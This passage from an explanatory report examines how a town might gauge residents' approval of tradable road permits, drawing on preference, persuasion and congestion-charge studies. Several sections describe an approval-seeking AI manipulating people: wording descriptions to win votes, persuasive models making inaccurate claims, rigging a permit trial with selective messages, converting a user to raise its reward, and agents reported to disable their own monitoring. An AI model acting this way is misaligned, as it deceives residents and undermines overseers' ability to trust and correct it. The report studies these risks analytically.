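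This seriously challenges construction, because the best-known experiments supporting it use options that are closely matched or hard to value. The two bets in each pair were worth almost the same. Nobody has shown that a cleverly worded question can make most people want to hear the scream for an hour without pay. If residents have strong dispositions about markets, fairness or planning ahead, a leaflet might shift their answers by a few points without creating their opinions.

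In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) describe a middle position that they say most researchers accept, in which people construct preferences when they are new to a subject. These preferences can then become more stable with experience. A stable preference may therefore still have been created rather than revealed, because one that started out arbitrary and became stable would look the same a year later as one that had been there from the start.

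So stable preferences alone don't show which view is right. A better test would vary how people first hear about the option. Suppose half the town first hears permits described as "a fair share of the road" and the other half as "a market in driving", and both halves then get the same information and plenty of practice. If Plott is right, the halves' preferences should converge. If the result is more like the experiments with noise, each half should become consistent, but the two should still differ. Simonson's view implies that, whichever description people heard, researchers could partly predict their eventual reactions from traits measured before anyone mentioned permits.

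The evidence is mixed. The groups that heard the scream failed to converge over nine rounds, which counts against simple discovery, though 25 minutes in a laboratory is not much experience. The ranking of annoyances held steady whatever number people had seen, which fits Simonson better. Different parts of the same answer may have different origins. Ruth surely disliked being late for a patient before the survey, but the value in pounds of avoiding a nightly price check may not have existed until somebody asked for it.

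### Making people choose before they explain

If people learn their preferences by using them, the order of questions should matter. Hauser, Dong and Ding (2014), in *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences*, tested this with cars and mobile phones. They varied the order of three tasks and gave participants an incentive to answer truthfully. Participants chose between realistic products, as in conjoint analysis, completed Casemap (a structured questionnaire about features and their importance), and described what they wanted in their own words.

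The cars varied in 53 respects and the phones in 22, which made choosing between them about as hard as in a real market. One to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants which cars or phones they would consider, and checked which of the earlier answers best predicted this.

People who had already worked through hard, realistic choices described what they wanted more accurately, and those descriptions still held weeks later. People who had to describe their preferences first did worse. Stating a preference too early also interfered with their later descriptions, even after they had a chance to reflect. This resembles the result with the noises, where an early answer shaped later ones.

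This suggests that the town council would be making a mistake if it opened by asking residents what they think of tradable permits. Residents could first plan a week of journeys under several versions of the scheme, deciding when to drive, when to buy permits and what to give up, and then give their opinion. Asking everyone to declare a position at the start of a public meeting may do lasting damage to the quality of their answers.

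Engaging Market Research's *Are Consumer Preferences Deep or Shallow?* objects to calling the results of this process true preferences. The post uses the example of Maria, a customer from the paper. If there had been no Audi dealership near her, she might have been just as happy with her second choice and told an equally good story about why it suited her. On this view, the result depends on the steps that led to it, and someone who started the process over could reach a different one.

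The experiments don't show whether the demanding tasks revealed preferences or created them, because they tested whether people's descriptions matched their own later answers. The two would also match if the tasks had created a preference that people then remembered. But the practical advice holds either way. If residents are going to construct their view of permits, it seems better to do so while working out how to get to their first appointment than while reacting to a slogan.

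### When the AI that wants approval writes the description

The town's AI raises another problem because it may both invent the plan and describe it to residents. If its training rewards approval, it can earn a higher score by improving either the plan or the description, and writing a new description usually takes less work.

Experiments from 2025 give some idea of how much a description can change people's views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the models moved people by about 9 points on average. A model set up to be as persuasive as possible moved them by about 16. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and changes to the instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring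 the argument to the individual made much less difference.

Suppose the town is evenly split on permits and opinions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 points. In a vote, a 9-point shift would raise support from 50% to about 64%, and a 16-point shift would raise it to about 74%. The council would see a comfortable majority even though the plan had not changed.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive models filled their replies with facts and figures, and in the most persuasive set-up nearly a third of the claims were inaccurate. A resident impressed by the amount of evidence for permits could have been reading made-up statistics.

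In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that a model arguing for Kamala Harris in the American presidential election moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while models in Canadian and Polish elections moved opposition voters by about 10. The models became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. The team also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Many voters probably had less settled views about psychedelics than about Donald Trump.

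That pattern is worrying for novel options because residents haven't taken sides on permits, so an AI might sway them more than it sways people on familiar issues. Neither study tested this directly, and both used models that are now at least a generation old.

A conversation can change someone's opinion without manipulating them. If Ruth opposes permits because she thinks the council will pocket the money, and the AI correctly tells her that it won't, her new approval is better founded than her old disapproval. The persuasion experiments measured this kind of change together with manipulation. Approval is false when it depends on a false claim, on the AI leaving out an important drawback, or on a phrase that would lose its effect if Ruth noticed how it was influencing her. Omissions are the hardest of these to catch, because a description can mention only the shorter drives and still contain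 no errors.

An AI can also mislead a council without persuading anyone. Suppose it writes 20 descriptions of the permits and tests each on 200 residents, and exactly half the town supports the scheme whatever the wording. The description with the most support will show about 57% on average, by luck alone, which looks like a majority. Testing that description on new residents would correct this error, but it wouldn't correct for a description that wins people over by hiding the price checks, since that would work on the new residents too.

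### Testing the answer by changing the question

The council can find out how much the description matters by testing several. Five writers could independently explain the scheme from the same list of facts, and the council could give each version to 200 residents chosen at random. With true support at 60%, chance would typically move each group's result by about 3.5 points, so results ranging from 57% to 63% would give no sign that the wording mattered. Results ranging from 38% to 71% would show that it mattered a great deal, and that a survey using only one version would mostly have measured the effect of that version's wording.

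The writers have to be independent for this to work, because five descriptions from one language model may all omit the same thing. One writer should oppose the scheme and get as much help from AI as the supporters do. Otherwise the comparison is between a skilled advocate and an amateur. Someone who wrote none of the descriptions should check the facts in all of them.

Residents could also read both cases, with half reading the case for permits first and half reading the case against first. Everyone then has the same information, so any gap between the halves must come from the order or from chance. The experiments with several starting numbers suggest that such a gap is quite likely. If 58% of those who read the favourable case first support permits, but only 44% of those who read it second do, the average of 51% is not good evidence that the town has a majority in favour.

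Asking the same people again after a few weeks, with the same description, shows how stable their answers are. The council should compare each person's two answers as well as the totals, because support can stay at 60% while hundreds of residents switch in opposite directions.

| Support under different descriptions | The same people, asked again | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Mostly repeat their answers | Residents have a view that doesn't depend much on the wording |
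| Similar | Often switch | Few residents have a settled view, and the switches cancel out |
| Different | Mostly repeat their answers | The first description has stuck |
| Different | Often switch | Residents are unsure, and the wording tips them one way or the other |

The third row is the only one that repeated questions alone would miss. Its answers look like firm opinions, just as the payments people asked for to hear the scream looked like firm valuations. The problem shows up only in a comparison with residents who heard something else first.

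When the descriptions produce different answers, the council can swap sentences between them to find out which ones are responsible. The difference may come from a misunderstanding, such as whether the cap holds when demand for driving grows, which a clearer explanation could correct. But if it comes from calling the scheme "rationing" in one version and "a fair share" in the other, there may be no mistake to correct, because residents could agree on what the permits do and still have to decide whether to think of them as rationing or as a fair share.

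## Do people judge better after a realistic preview or a trial?

Residents who have only read about the permits have to imagine a week of using them, and different descriptions lead them to imagine different weeks. The town could build a realistic preview that takes each participant an hour or two, or run the scheme for several months and ask people afterwards. Either should produce better-informed answers than a leaflet. But a trial can change what people want, so approval at the end of one is harder to interpret than it looks.

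### Information acceleration

In the early 1990s, researchers at MIT developed a kind of preview for products that weren't on sale yet, and called it information acceleration. Urban, Weinberg and Hauser (1994), in *Premarket Forecasting of Really New Products*, describe how they used it in Los Angeles in 1991 for a car maker that was planning a two-seat electric car, the Apex, for the 1995 model year. It worked as follows:

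1. They put participants in the future market. People read short texts that evoked the mid-1990s, then newspaper articles from that imagined time about air pollution and places to charge a car.
2. They let participants choose what to look at. On a computer, people could walk around the Apex in a virtual showroom, question a salesperson, watch advertisements, read a motoring magazine's report, or listen to actors playing other drivers. They could visit these sources in any order and stay as long as they liked. They also drove an ordinary car that had been converted to electric power.
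3. After each source, they asked participants how likely they were to buy the car, on a scale from 0 to 100.
4. They corrected the answers using a car with known sales. Another group went through the same process for the Toyota Celica, and the resulting forecast was 10% higher than the Celica's real sales. The researchers assumed that the Apex forecast would be too high by the same proportion.

Participants who had finished looking around put their chance of buying an Apex at 53% on average. People tend to overstate their chances of buying each car they are considering, and adjusting for this lowered the average to 24%. That figure does not include the Celica correction.

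The purchase probabilities also had to be corrected for the imagined future setting. Some participants previewed an economical petrol car, half of them in an imagined 1995 and half in the present. Those in 1995 gave purchase probabilities about 26% higher. Buyers might care more about fuel by then, or participants who had just read about pollution might have wanted to sound responsible. The data fit both explanations, so the company's managers decided to treat half of the increase as real.

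The researchers then allowed for how many buyers would hear of the car, live near a charging point and visit a dealer. They forecast 3,641 first-year sales in a market of 1.2 million cars, with some figures altered to protect the company. The company postponed the launch, so nobody could compare the forecast with real sales.

### How well the previews predicted

In *Information Acceleration*, Urban, Hauser and colleagues (1995) tested the method on three other products. For a sports car, they compared the computer showroom with a physical one. Of 177 participants, 66 left the computer to see a real Buick or Mazda and talk to the same salesman who appeared in the videos. Their purchase probabilities didn't differ significantly from those of people who stayed at the computer, and both groups spent just under three and a half minutes looking. The preview was sensitive enough to detect a preference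 for the Mazda. But individual answers varied by about 26 points around the average, so the study could easily have missed a five-point difference between the showrooms.

The next product was a machine that would let doctors analyse blood in their own surgeries. Doctors from 20 medical practices discussed it with their own technician, while doctors from 17 others watched a recorded technician whose opinion matched their own technician's. The final average purchase probability was 32% in the first group and 30% in the second. In both groups, it had been higher, at about 36%, after the first thing the doctors saw. With 37 practices, that drop could be due to chance, but the researchers take it as a warning against forecasts that rely on a first exposure.

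These tests only compared one artificial setting with another. The third test, which used a camera with a new film format, could be compared with real sales. The researchers made their forecast in 1992, and the camera went on sale in August 1993.

| Forecast | Average monthly error, to May 1994 | Average monthly error, after May 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| As made in 1992 | 27% | 106% |
| Recalculated with the actual prices, advertising and distribution | 5% | 72% |
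| Also scaled down to match average sales after May | – | 11% |

The recalculated forecast accounts for the company charging 30% to 50% more than planned and advertising more heavily. In May 1994, *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine that tests products, published a critical article about the camera. The preview had included an imaginary magazine article that was much more favorable. The company later showed 42 people one of the two articles, and those who read the real one were about a quarter as likely as the others to say they would visit a shop to look for the camera.

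The 5% error is impressive, although calculating it required information that nobody had in 1992. It suggests that the preview accurately predicted how people would respond to the camera under the conditions it described. The 11% figure is much weaker evidence, because the researchers fitted the scaling factor to the same sales they were trying to match. A preview of the permits might similarly predict how residents would react to a price of £4 a week and a supportive local paper, but fail when the price reached £6 and the paper turned against the scheme.

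One remedy is to preview several futures, including a hostile one. Urban and colleagues recommend this, but none of their clients was willing to pay for more than one. Each study cost between $100,000 and $750,000, largely because of the films and articles. An AI could now produce most of that material far more cheaply, though the town would need someone independent to check that an AI promoting the permits hadn't made the imagined future too pleasant.

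The correction in the last step is harder to get right, because it needs a comparable product with a known result. The researchers found a good match for a home shopping service in Prodigy, an online service, but ordinary mobile phones were a poorer match for a new digital mobile service. For the permits, the town might preview its bike-hire scheme to people who have just moved there and compare their answers with what established residents think of it. But bike hire is optional and has nothing like the nightly price check.

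Suppose 60% of residents support permits after the preview. If previews overstate support by 10%, as with the Celica, the corrected figure is 55%. If they overstate it by 30%, the figure is 46%, and the town would vote no. The town has less basis for choosing between these corrections the less a plan resembles anything it has tried.

A preview is also short, so Ruth could check two weeks of imaginary permit prices in an hour without finding out how she would feel about checking them every night for a year. Urban and colleagues acknowledge that a preview can also miss the new uses people discover by owning a product. Buyers of video recorders, for example, learned to record programmes and watch them later.

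### First ratings of new ideas

People rate most new ideas from a written description, without a preview. Two studies of research proposals suggest that these ratings can be wrong in opposite directions.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a real grant competition at an American medical school. The team randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who scored them from 1 to 10 for likely impact. To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature.

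The most novel fifth of proposals got markedly lower scores, even after the team adjusted for differences such as the author's publication record. Among the less novel proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more problems. If the same is true of traffic, the town's transport economist may judge the permits more harshly than the neighbours do.

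Boudreau and colleagues think the reviewers misunderstood ideas that didn't fit what they knew. But the team didn't follow the proposals to see how they turned out, and can't rule out that very novel research has worse prospects on average, which would make the low scores fair.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, did follow ideas through. They took 43 ideas for research on language models, 19 from human experts and 24 from an AI, and randomly assigned them to researchers who spent about 100 hours each carrying them out. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then rated the results. Other experts had already rated the proposals, so the team could compare the scores, which again ran from 1 to 10:

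| | Effectiveness, before | Effectiveness, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Experts rated the AI's ideas clearly higher before anyone had tried them, but that advantage disappeared afterward. The AI's ideas even ended up rated slightly lower, though with 43 projects that difference could be chance. The AI was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about the ideas of current models. They do show how much experts can change their opinions after seeing results. In most cases, an idea's first rating was only weakly related to its later one.

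The reviewers' comments help explain why. Those who read only the proposals often assumed the method would work, and one wrote that the paper would be solid "assuming the experiments are successful". Reviewers who saw the results noticed that the method hadn't worked, was expensive to run, or hadn't been compared with the obvious alternatives. A few AI ideas had also included plans for studies with human raters that proved too costly, but leaving those ideas out didn't change the result.

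Both errors could affect how residents judge the permits. They might rate the scheme too low because it is unlike anything they know, as the Delft participants may have done with tradable credits. They might also rate it too high because the AI's proposal assumes that the trading app works and the queues disappear. The town has no standard correction to apply, and without a trial it can't tell which error is larger.

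### The Stockholm trial

Stockholm held such a trial for a peak-hour charge, and *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) describes how it came about. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. The party won but needed the Greens' support to form a national government, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charges in return. The opposition, confident of winning, called for a referendum. The city decided to hold the vote after the trial, and this timing proved crucial.

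From January 3 to July 31, 2006, drivers paid each time they crossed the edge of Stockholm's inner city on a weekday between 6:30 and 18:30. *The Stockholm congestion charges* gives the price as €1 to €2 per crossing, up to €6 a day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30% to 50%.

Eliasson compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote on the charges. The figures leave out people who didn't know.

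| When | In favour |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 53% |
| September 2006, the referendum itself | 53% |
| December 2007, after the charges returned permanently | 65% |
| 2010 | 67% |
| 2011 | 68% |

The surveys covered slightly different areas, but this shifts the figures by only about three points. The referendum result depended more on who was allowed to vote. Several neighbouring municipalities held their own non-binding votes, and counting these together with the referendum gives a majority against. However, only municipalities where polls already showed opposition chose to hold these extra votes.

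An AI that asked residents in 2005 would have predicted a heavy defeat for the charges. It could have predicted their driving much better with a standard transport model based on travel times and costs. One such model forecast that traffic across the boundary would fall by 16% during charging hours, and it fell by 20%. The same kind of model couldn't explain why people who had opposed the charges came to support them.

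### Why opinion changed

Eliasson finds little evidence for most commentators' assumption that support rose because the charges worked better than people expected. People's belief that the charges reduced congestion rose only modestly when the trial began, and by 2011 it had returned to about its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charges had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Personal advantage doesn't explain the change either, because support rose at a similar rate among people with and without cars. Among drivers who paid often, support rose from 15% to 53%.

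Winslott-Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues, in *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (2008), found that better knowledge of the charges' effects was not the main reason support rose. They suggest that people learned from personal experience how the charges affected their own well-being. If so, a trial can teach residents something that a leaflet can't. For example, someone who dreads rearranging their life around a charge may find that they hardly notice it. But support also rose among people who never paid, and so had little to rearrange.

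Gothenburg introduced congestion charges in January 2013. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, surveyed people there before and after, and found that opinion of the charges had again improved. They conclude that the main cause was status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever is already in place, and that none of the change came from benefits being larger than expected. Mistra Urban Futures' *Lessons Learned from the Implementation in Gothenburg* (2017) adds that the charges didn't affect how satisfied people were with their travel.

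Status quo bias may not explain all of the change in Stockholm. The charges had been off for several weeks when the city voted, so free roads were the status quo again, and voters still approved the charges. But a few weeks in late summer may not have been long enough for people to get used to free roads again.

Eliasson prefers an explanation from social psychology. People who have no view of something new borrow one from something familiar, and in 2005 the charges reminded many people of taxes or attacks on drivers. After the referendum, the centre-right parties that had opposed the charges took office, kept their promise to respect the result, and earmarked the money for a new bypass. People came to see the charges as an ordinary way to manage traffic and pay for roads rather than a campaign against cars. If this is right, part of the change came from what politicians did after the trial,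 which no preview of the charges could have included.

Asking people afterwards how their behavior and views changed is unreliable, because they remember the change badly. Private car trips across the boundary fell by about 30%, but drivers' own accounts implied a fall of only 5% to 10%. In 2006, 29% of those surveyed supported the charges and said they had become more positive about them that year. A year later, only 13% remembered becoming more positive in 2006. If the town tries out permits, it will need to record residents' views before the trial starts.

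Approval gained this way can also be lost. Slides published by the International Transport Forum describe support in Stockholm as "unstable" and report that it fell after a later revision of the charges.

### Approval by people who have changed

If the main thing that changed between 2005 and 2011 was what Stockholm's residents were used to, their later opinion isn't obviously better than their earlier one. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to impose an unpopular policy because voters will like it afterwards, and quotes a colleague's worry that planners could treat changeable preferences as permission to shape them.

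The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a more general reason to doubt both opinions. In the usual theory of rational choice, people estimate how good each possible outcome would be for them, weight that value by the outcome's probability, and pick the action with the best total. Paul argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) that people can't make this estimate for some experiences. She starts with a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every scientific fact about colour but doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't know whether seeing it will delight or frighten her, or how much.

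Paul thinks people deciding whether to have a first child are in Mary's position. Parenthood is *epistemically transformative*, meaning that only the experience can teach them what it is like. For many it is also *personally transformative*, because it replaces some of the preferences they would have used to judge it. Paul concludes that it isn't rational to choose or reject parenthood based on what one imagines it would be like. She sets aside other kinds of reasons, such as the effect of another person on the environment.

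Asking people who have already been through the change may not help. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. The person's friends and relatives have all done it and say it is the best thing that ever happened to them. They may be telling the truth, but they are judging by tastes they acquired when they became vampires.

*Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that new experiences usually resemble old ones closely enough to give people partial knowledge of them, and that this is often enough to assign rough probabilities to how much they would enjoy the new experience. This seems right for permits. The nightly price check would be new to Ruth, but she has watched the price of a train ticket go up while she was deciding. A preview would give her an experience that resembles the price check more closely. Partial knowledge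 helps less with personal transformation, because Ruth could predict exactly how she will feel in a year and still wonder why those feelings should take priority over the ones she has now.

Permits might change what Ruth regards as normal, though they probably won't change who she is. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) explains why that matters. In the fable behind the title, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, and people form them without choosing to or noticing. The fox is no longer frustrated, but that doesn't justify keeping the grapes out of its reach. Residents who can't avoid a charge may similarly decide that it was a good idea.

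Learning and adaptation can produce the same survey results. Suppose Ruth goes from opposing permits to supporting them because her drive is shorter and she now has time for breakfast. Her neighbour makes the same switch because he has stopped thinking about the permits. A survey would count each of them as one more supporter.

### When an AI can change the preferences it is judged by

An AI trained to produce approval might design a trial to maximise approval at the end, whereas nobody designed the Stockholm trial that way. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a mathematical model in which a person's scores for the AI's actions can change, including as a result of those actions.

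In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see any, so he gives the AI −100 the first time it shows him one. But this turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives it +100 each time. Over ten rounds, the AI collects −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 points. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two rounds ahead. Bob is then glad that it did, although he would originally have wanted it never to start.

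The numbers alone don't show that this is wrong. The same scores could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count. Applied to the town, five of them look like this:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Residents as they are at the start | Locks in their first opinion, even if they would later have good reason to change it |
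| Residents as they are at each moment | Upsetting people briefly pays off if it makes them easier to please later |
| Residents as they are at the end | The AI has free rein to change them on the way |
| Residents as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them reach a better view than they would have reached anyway |
| Every version of the residents that the AI could bring about, each of which must like the plan at least as much as the AI doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

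The first rule can fail in another way. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of becoming a poet. An AI that serves this original wish will encourage him to become one, even though he will then hate the life. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules either encourage influence people may not want or are too cautious to be practical. They compare the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to the rule that counts only the final judgement, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

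An AI running a permit trial would have many small ways to influence its final score. It could hand out extra permits in the month before the vote to make prices unusually low. It could message Ruth on mornings when her drive was quick and stay silent on the others. It could do all this without saying anything false, and residents would then be voting on a better scheme than the one they were going to get.

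### Testing later approval

The most useful test is whether residents would also have come to approve of the alternative. Suppose the town tries permits in one district and a peak-hour charge in a similar one. After a year, support for permits has risen from 35% to 65% in the permit district, and support for the charge has risen from 40% to 70% in the other. Because both gained 30 points, the town can conclude that people get used to road pricing, but the rise gives it no reason to prefer permits. If support for the charge had risen only to 45%, familiarity alone would be a less likely explanation for the success of permits, though permits might still just be easier to get used to.

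The town could also ask each district about the other's scheme. If each prefers its own, that looks like status quo bias. If both prefer permits, that would be much better evidence that people favor them. Stockholm had no such comparison, so its 68% doesn't show whether residents would have come to like a ban on half the city's cars each day just as much.

Another test is to switch the scheme off for a few months and ask residents again whether they support it. If they supported permits because of something they had learned, such as how much time they saved, most of that support should remain. If they had only got used to the permits, their support should fade as they get used to free roads. Stockholm ran this test by accident, but its scheme was off only briefly before the referendum.

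Before the trial, residents could also say which reasons for changing their minds they would accept. Ruth might accept being won over by a shorter drive, but not by an app that tells her only about the good mornings. Because people remember their own changes of mind badly, the town should check these reasons against measured journey times and payments rather than what residents say later.

Measuring the AI's influence requires a separate comparison. Some residents could use permits through the AI's app, and others through a plain list of prices that the AI doesn't control. If 65% of the first group approve and 50% of the second, the AI is responsible for about 15 percentage points. That difference may come from useful advice about when to buy or from flattering messages, and somebody would have to read the messages to find out.

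Under the strictest rule in the table, every version of a resident must prefer the plan to doing nothing. Stockholm's charges fail this rule for anyone who opposed them in 2005 and supported them in 2011. A temporary trial followed by a vote might do better, because Ruth can oppose permits and still want to find out what they are like.

All of these tests depend on asking the right people. A care worker who can't afford the permits may give up her job or move away before the final survey. Stockholm's surveys sampled whoever lived there at the time, and 15% to 20% of people in the city move each year. The town should keep the names of everyone it asked at the start and find the ones who have left.

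## What should an AI do when it cannot tell?

After a survey that takes weeks and a trial that takes months, the town's AI may still be unsure whether residents would endorse the permits. It can go ahead with the scheme, drop it, ask residents, or run a reversible trial. The best choice depends on how likely residents are to endorse the permits and how much the town would gain or lose in each case.

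### Comparing the four choices

Suppose the AI estimates a 60% chance that the town would give its informed endorsement. If the scheme goes ahead and the town would endorse it, the town gains 10 units. If the town wouldn't endorse it, the town loses 50, because thousands of people have to rearrange their mornings around something they reject. Leaving the roads alone counts as 0. Going ahead at once is then worth

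$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 50 = -14$$

Dropping the plan is better, even though the town would probably have endorsed it. Going ahead makes sense only if the chance of endorsement is above 50/60, or about 83%.

If residents' answers are completely reliable, the AI can ask them, go ahead after a yes and stop after a no. Ignoring the time and effort of asking, this is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. But answers can mislead, as the experiments on wording and persuasion showed. Suppose a town that would reject the permits on reflection still says yes 20% of the time. The chance of adopting an unwanted scheme is then 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, and asking is worth only 6 − 0.08 × 50 = 2. If such a town says yes 30% of the time, asking is worth nothing, because a yes raises the chance of endorsement from 60% to 0.6/0.72, or 83%, where going ahead only breaks even. If the answers are any less reliable, the AI should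 drop the plan whatever residents say, so asking is pointless.

Mistaken refusals do less harm than mistaken approvals. If a town that would endorse the scheme says no a fifth of the time, but answers are otherwise reliable, the value of asking falls from 6 to 4.8. With these stakes, a leaflet that undersells the permits is safer than one that oversells them by the same amount.

A trial that reveals the true answer and loses only 5 when the scheme fails is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4.

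| Choice | Value at a 60% chance of endorsement | Chance of endorsement needed to beat dropping the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead at once | −14 | 83% |
| Drop the plan | 0 | – |
| Ask, with reliable answers | 6 | Any |
| Ask, with a mistaken yes 20% of the time | 2 | 50% |
| Ask, with a mistaken yes 30% of the time | 0 | 60% |
| Run a reversible trial | 4 | 33% |

The figures for asking leave out its cost. If asking costs nothing, it is better than a trial as long as fewer than 10% of the towns that would reject the scheme mistakenly say yes.

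The AI can also ask first and run a trial only after a yes. If a mistaken yes occurs 20% of the time, this is worth 6 − 0.08 × 5 = 5.6, not counting the burden of asking. That is more than either step alone is worth, because the survey screens out most of the bad cases and the trial catches the rest at a loss of 5 each instead of 50.

All of this depends on numbers the AI would have to estimate, especially the loss of 50 from a rejected scheme. If that loss were only 5, going ahead at once would be worth 4, the same as a trial.

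### Trials that change people or cannot be undone

The value of 4 is correct only if the trial reveals whether residents would have endorsed the permits. Part of the rise in support after Stockholm's trial may have come from people getting used to the charge, and a permit trial could have a similar effect. Suppose half of the towns that would otherwise have rejected the scheme come to approve of it during the trial, for reasons they wouldn't have accepted beforehand. If this approval doesn't count as endorsement, the trial is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 − 0.2 × 5 = −5. If it does count, the trial is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7.

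More data on residents' opinions wouldn't show which figure is right, because both calculations use the same predictions of what residents will say. The town would have to decide whose judgement counts, preferably before the trial starts. If it decides that approval of this kind doesn't count, the trial is worth running only if it wins over fewer than about 22% of the towns that would have said no.

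Trials can also be hard to reverse. By the time the permits end, a family may have sold its second car, and a care worker may have given up her job. People who make money from reselling permits will campaign to keep them. If every failed trial became permanent, running one would be worth −14, the same as going ahead at once. A trial breaks even if the chance that a failure can't be undone is 22%, the same figure as before, because this too turns a loss of 5 into a loss of 50. The council can lower that chance by having the permits lapse on a set date unless residents vote to continue them.

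### Asking when the first attempt is the last

Some plans can't have a reversible trial. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme version called the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Most theories of machine learning assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes and so can learn by trying everything, but this agent can't undo its first choice.

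Their solution is to give the agent a mentor, who shows it what they would do whenever it asks. The agent asks when a situation looks too unfamiliar, and otherwise relies on what it has already learned. The researchers prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero, and so does the share of occasions on which it asks. The assumptions matter because *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) had shown that an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, unless the mentor's way of choosing is simple enough to learn.

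The 2025 guarantee also weakens quickly as situations differ in more ways. Halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes 16 times as many decisions if situations vary along one dimension, and about four million times as many if they vary along ten.

A second limitation, which matters more for novel options, is that the proof guarantees only that the agent will do roughly as well as its mentor would have. A transport officer who has never thought of permits will never demonstrate them. To benefit from its own ideas, the AI has to ask the officer what they think of a proposal, as well as what they would do in the AI's place.

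### Inverse reward design

Before an agent can ask, it has to notice that its instructions don't cover the situation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission nobody had given, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way for an agent to work out where its instructions stop being informative.

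In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's routes, and checks it on a map of dirt and grass. It never occurs to her that the robot might meet lava, so her formula has no penalty for it. A robot that follows the formula literally will drive into lava whenever that is the shortest way to the target.

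Inverse reward design treats Alice's formula as evidence of what she wants, and only for the kind of map she had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote down and w the weights that capture what she really wants. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the features of the route that her formula produces on her own map, such as its length and the number of grass squares it crosses. The method assumes that Alice tends to write down weights that lead to good routes on that map:

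$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

This is the random utility formula again, with Alice choosing between formulas instead of products. The term $w\cdot\tilde\phi$ is the true value of the route, and Z(w) adds up the same expression for every formula she could have written. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the formula to what she wants:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\,P(w)$$

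Alice's map contains no lava, so no route on it crosses any. The weight on lava therefore adds nothing to the top or bottom of the fraction, and the robot's belief about that weight doesn't change. The robot learns that Alice dislikes grass, but nothing about how she feels about lava.

Calculating Z(w) exactly would mean planning a route for every possible formula, so the researchers use two approximations. One adds up a random sample of formulas. The other treats Alice's formula as if she had demonstrated its route several times on her own map.

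The robot can know that it is uncertain about lava and still walk into it. Suppose it loses 1 point per step and thinks a lava square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The direct route takes five steps and crosses one lava square, while the detour takes eight steps over dirt.

| Route | If lava is worth −10 | If 0 | If +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −15 | −5 | +5 | −5 | −15 |
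| Around it | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average drives through the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample plausible weights and choose the route with the best worst case, here the detour. This is pessimistic, but it penalises a route only when plausible readings of Alice's wishes disagree about it.

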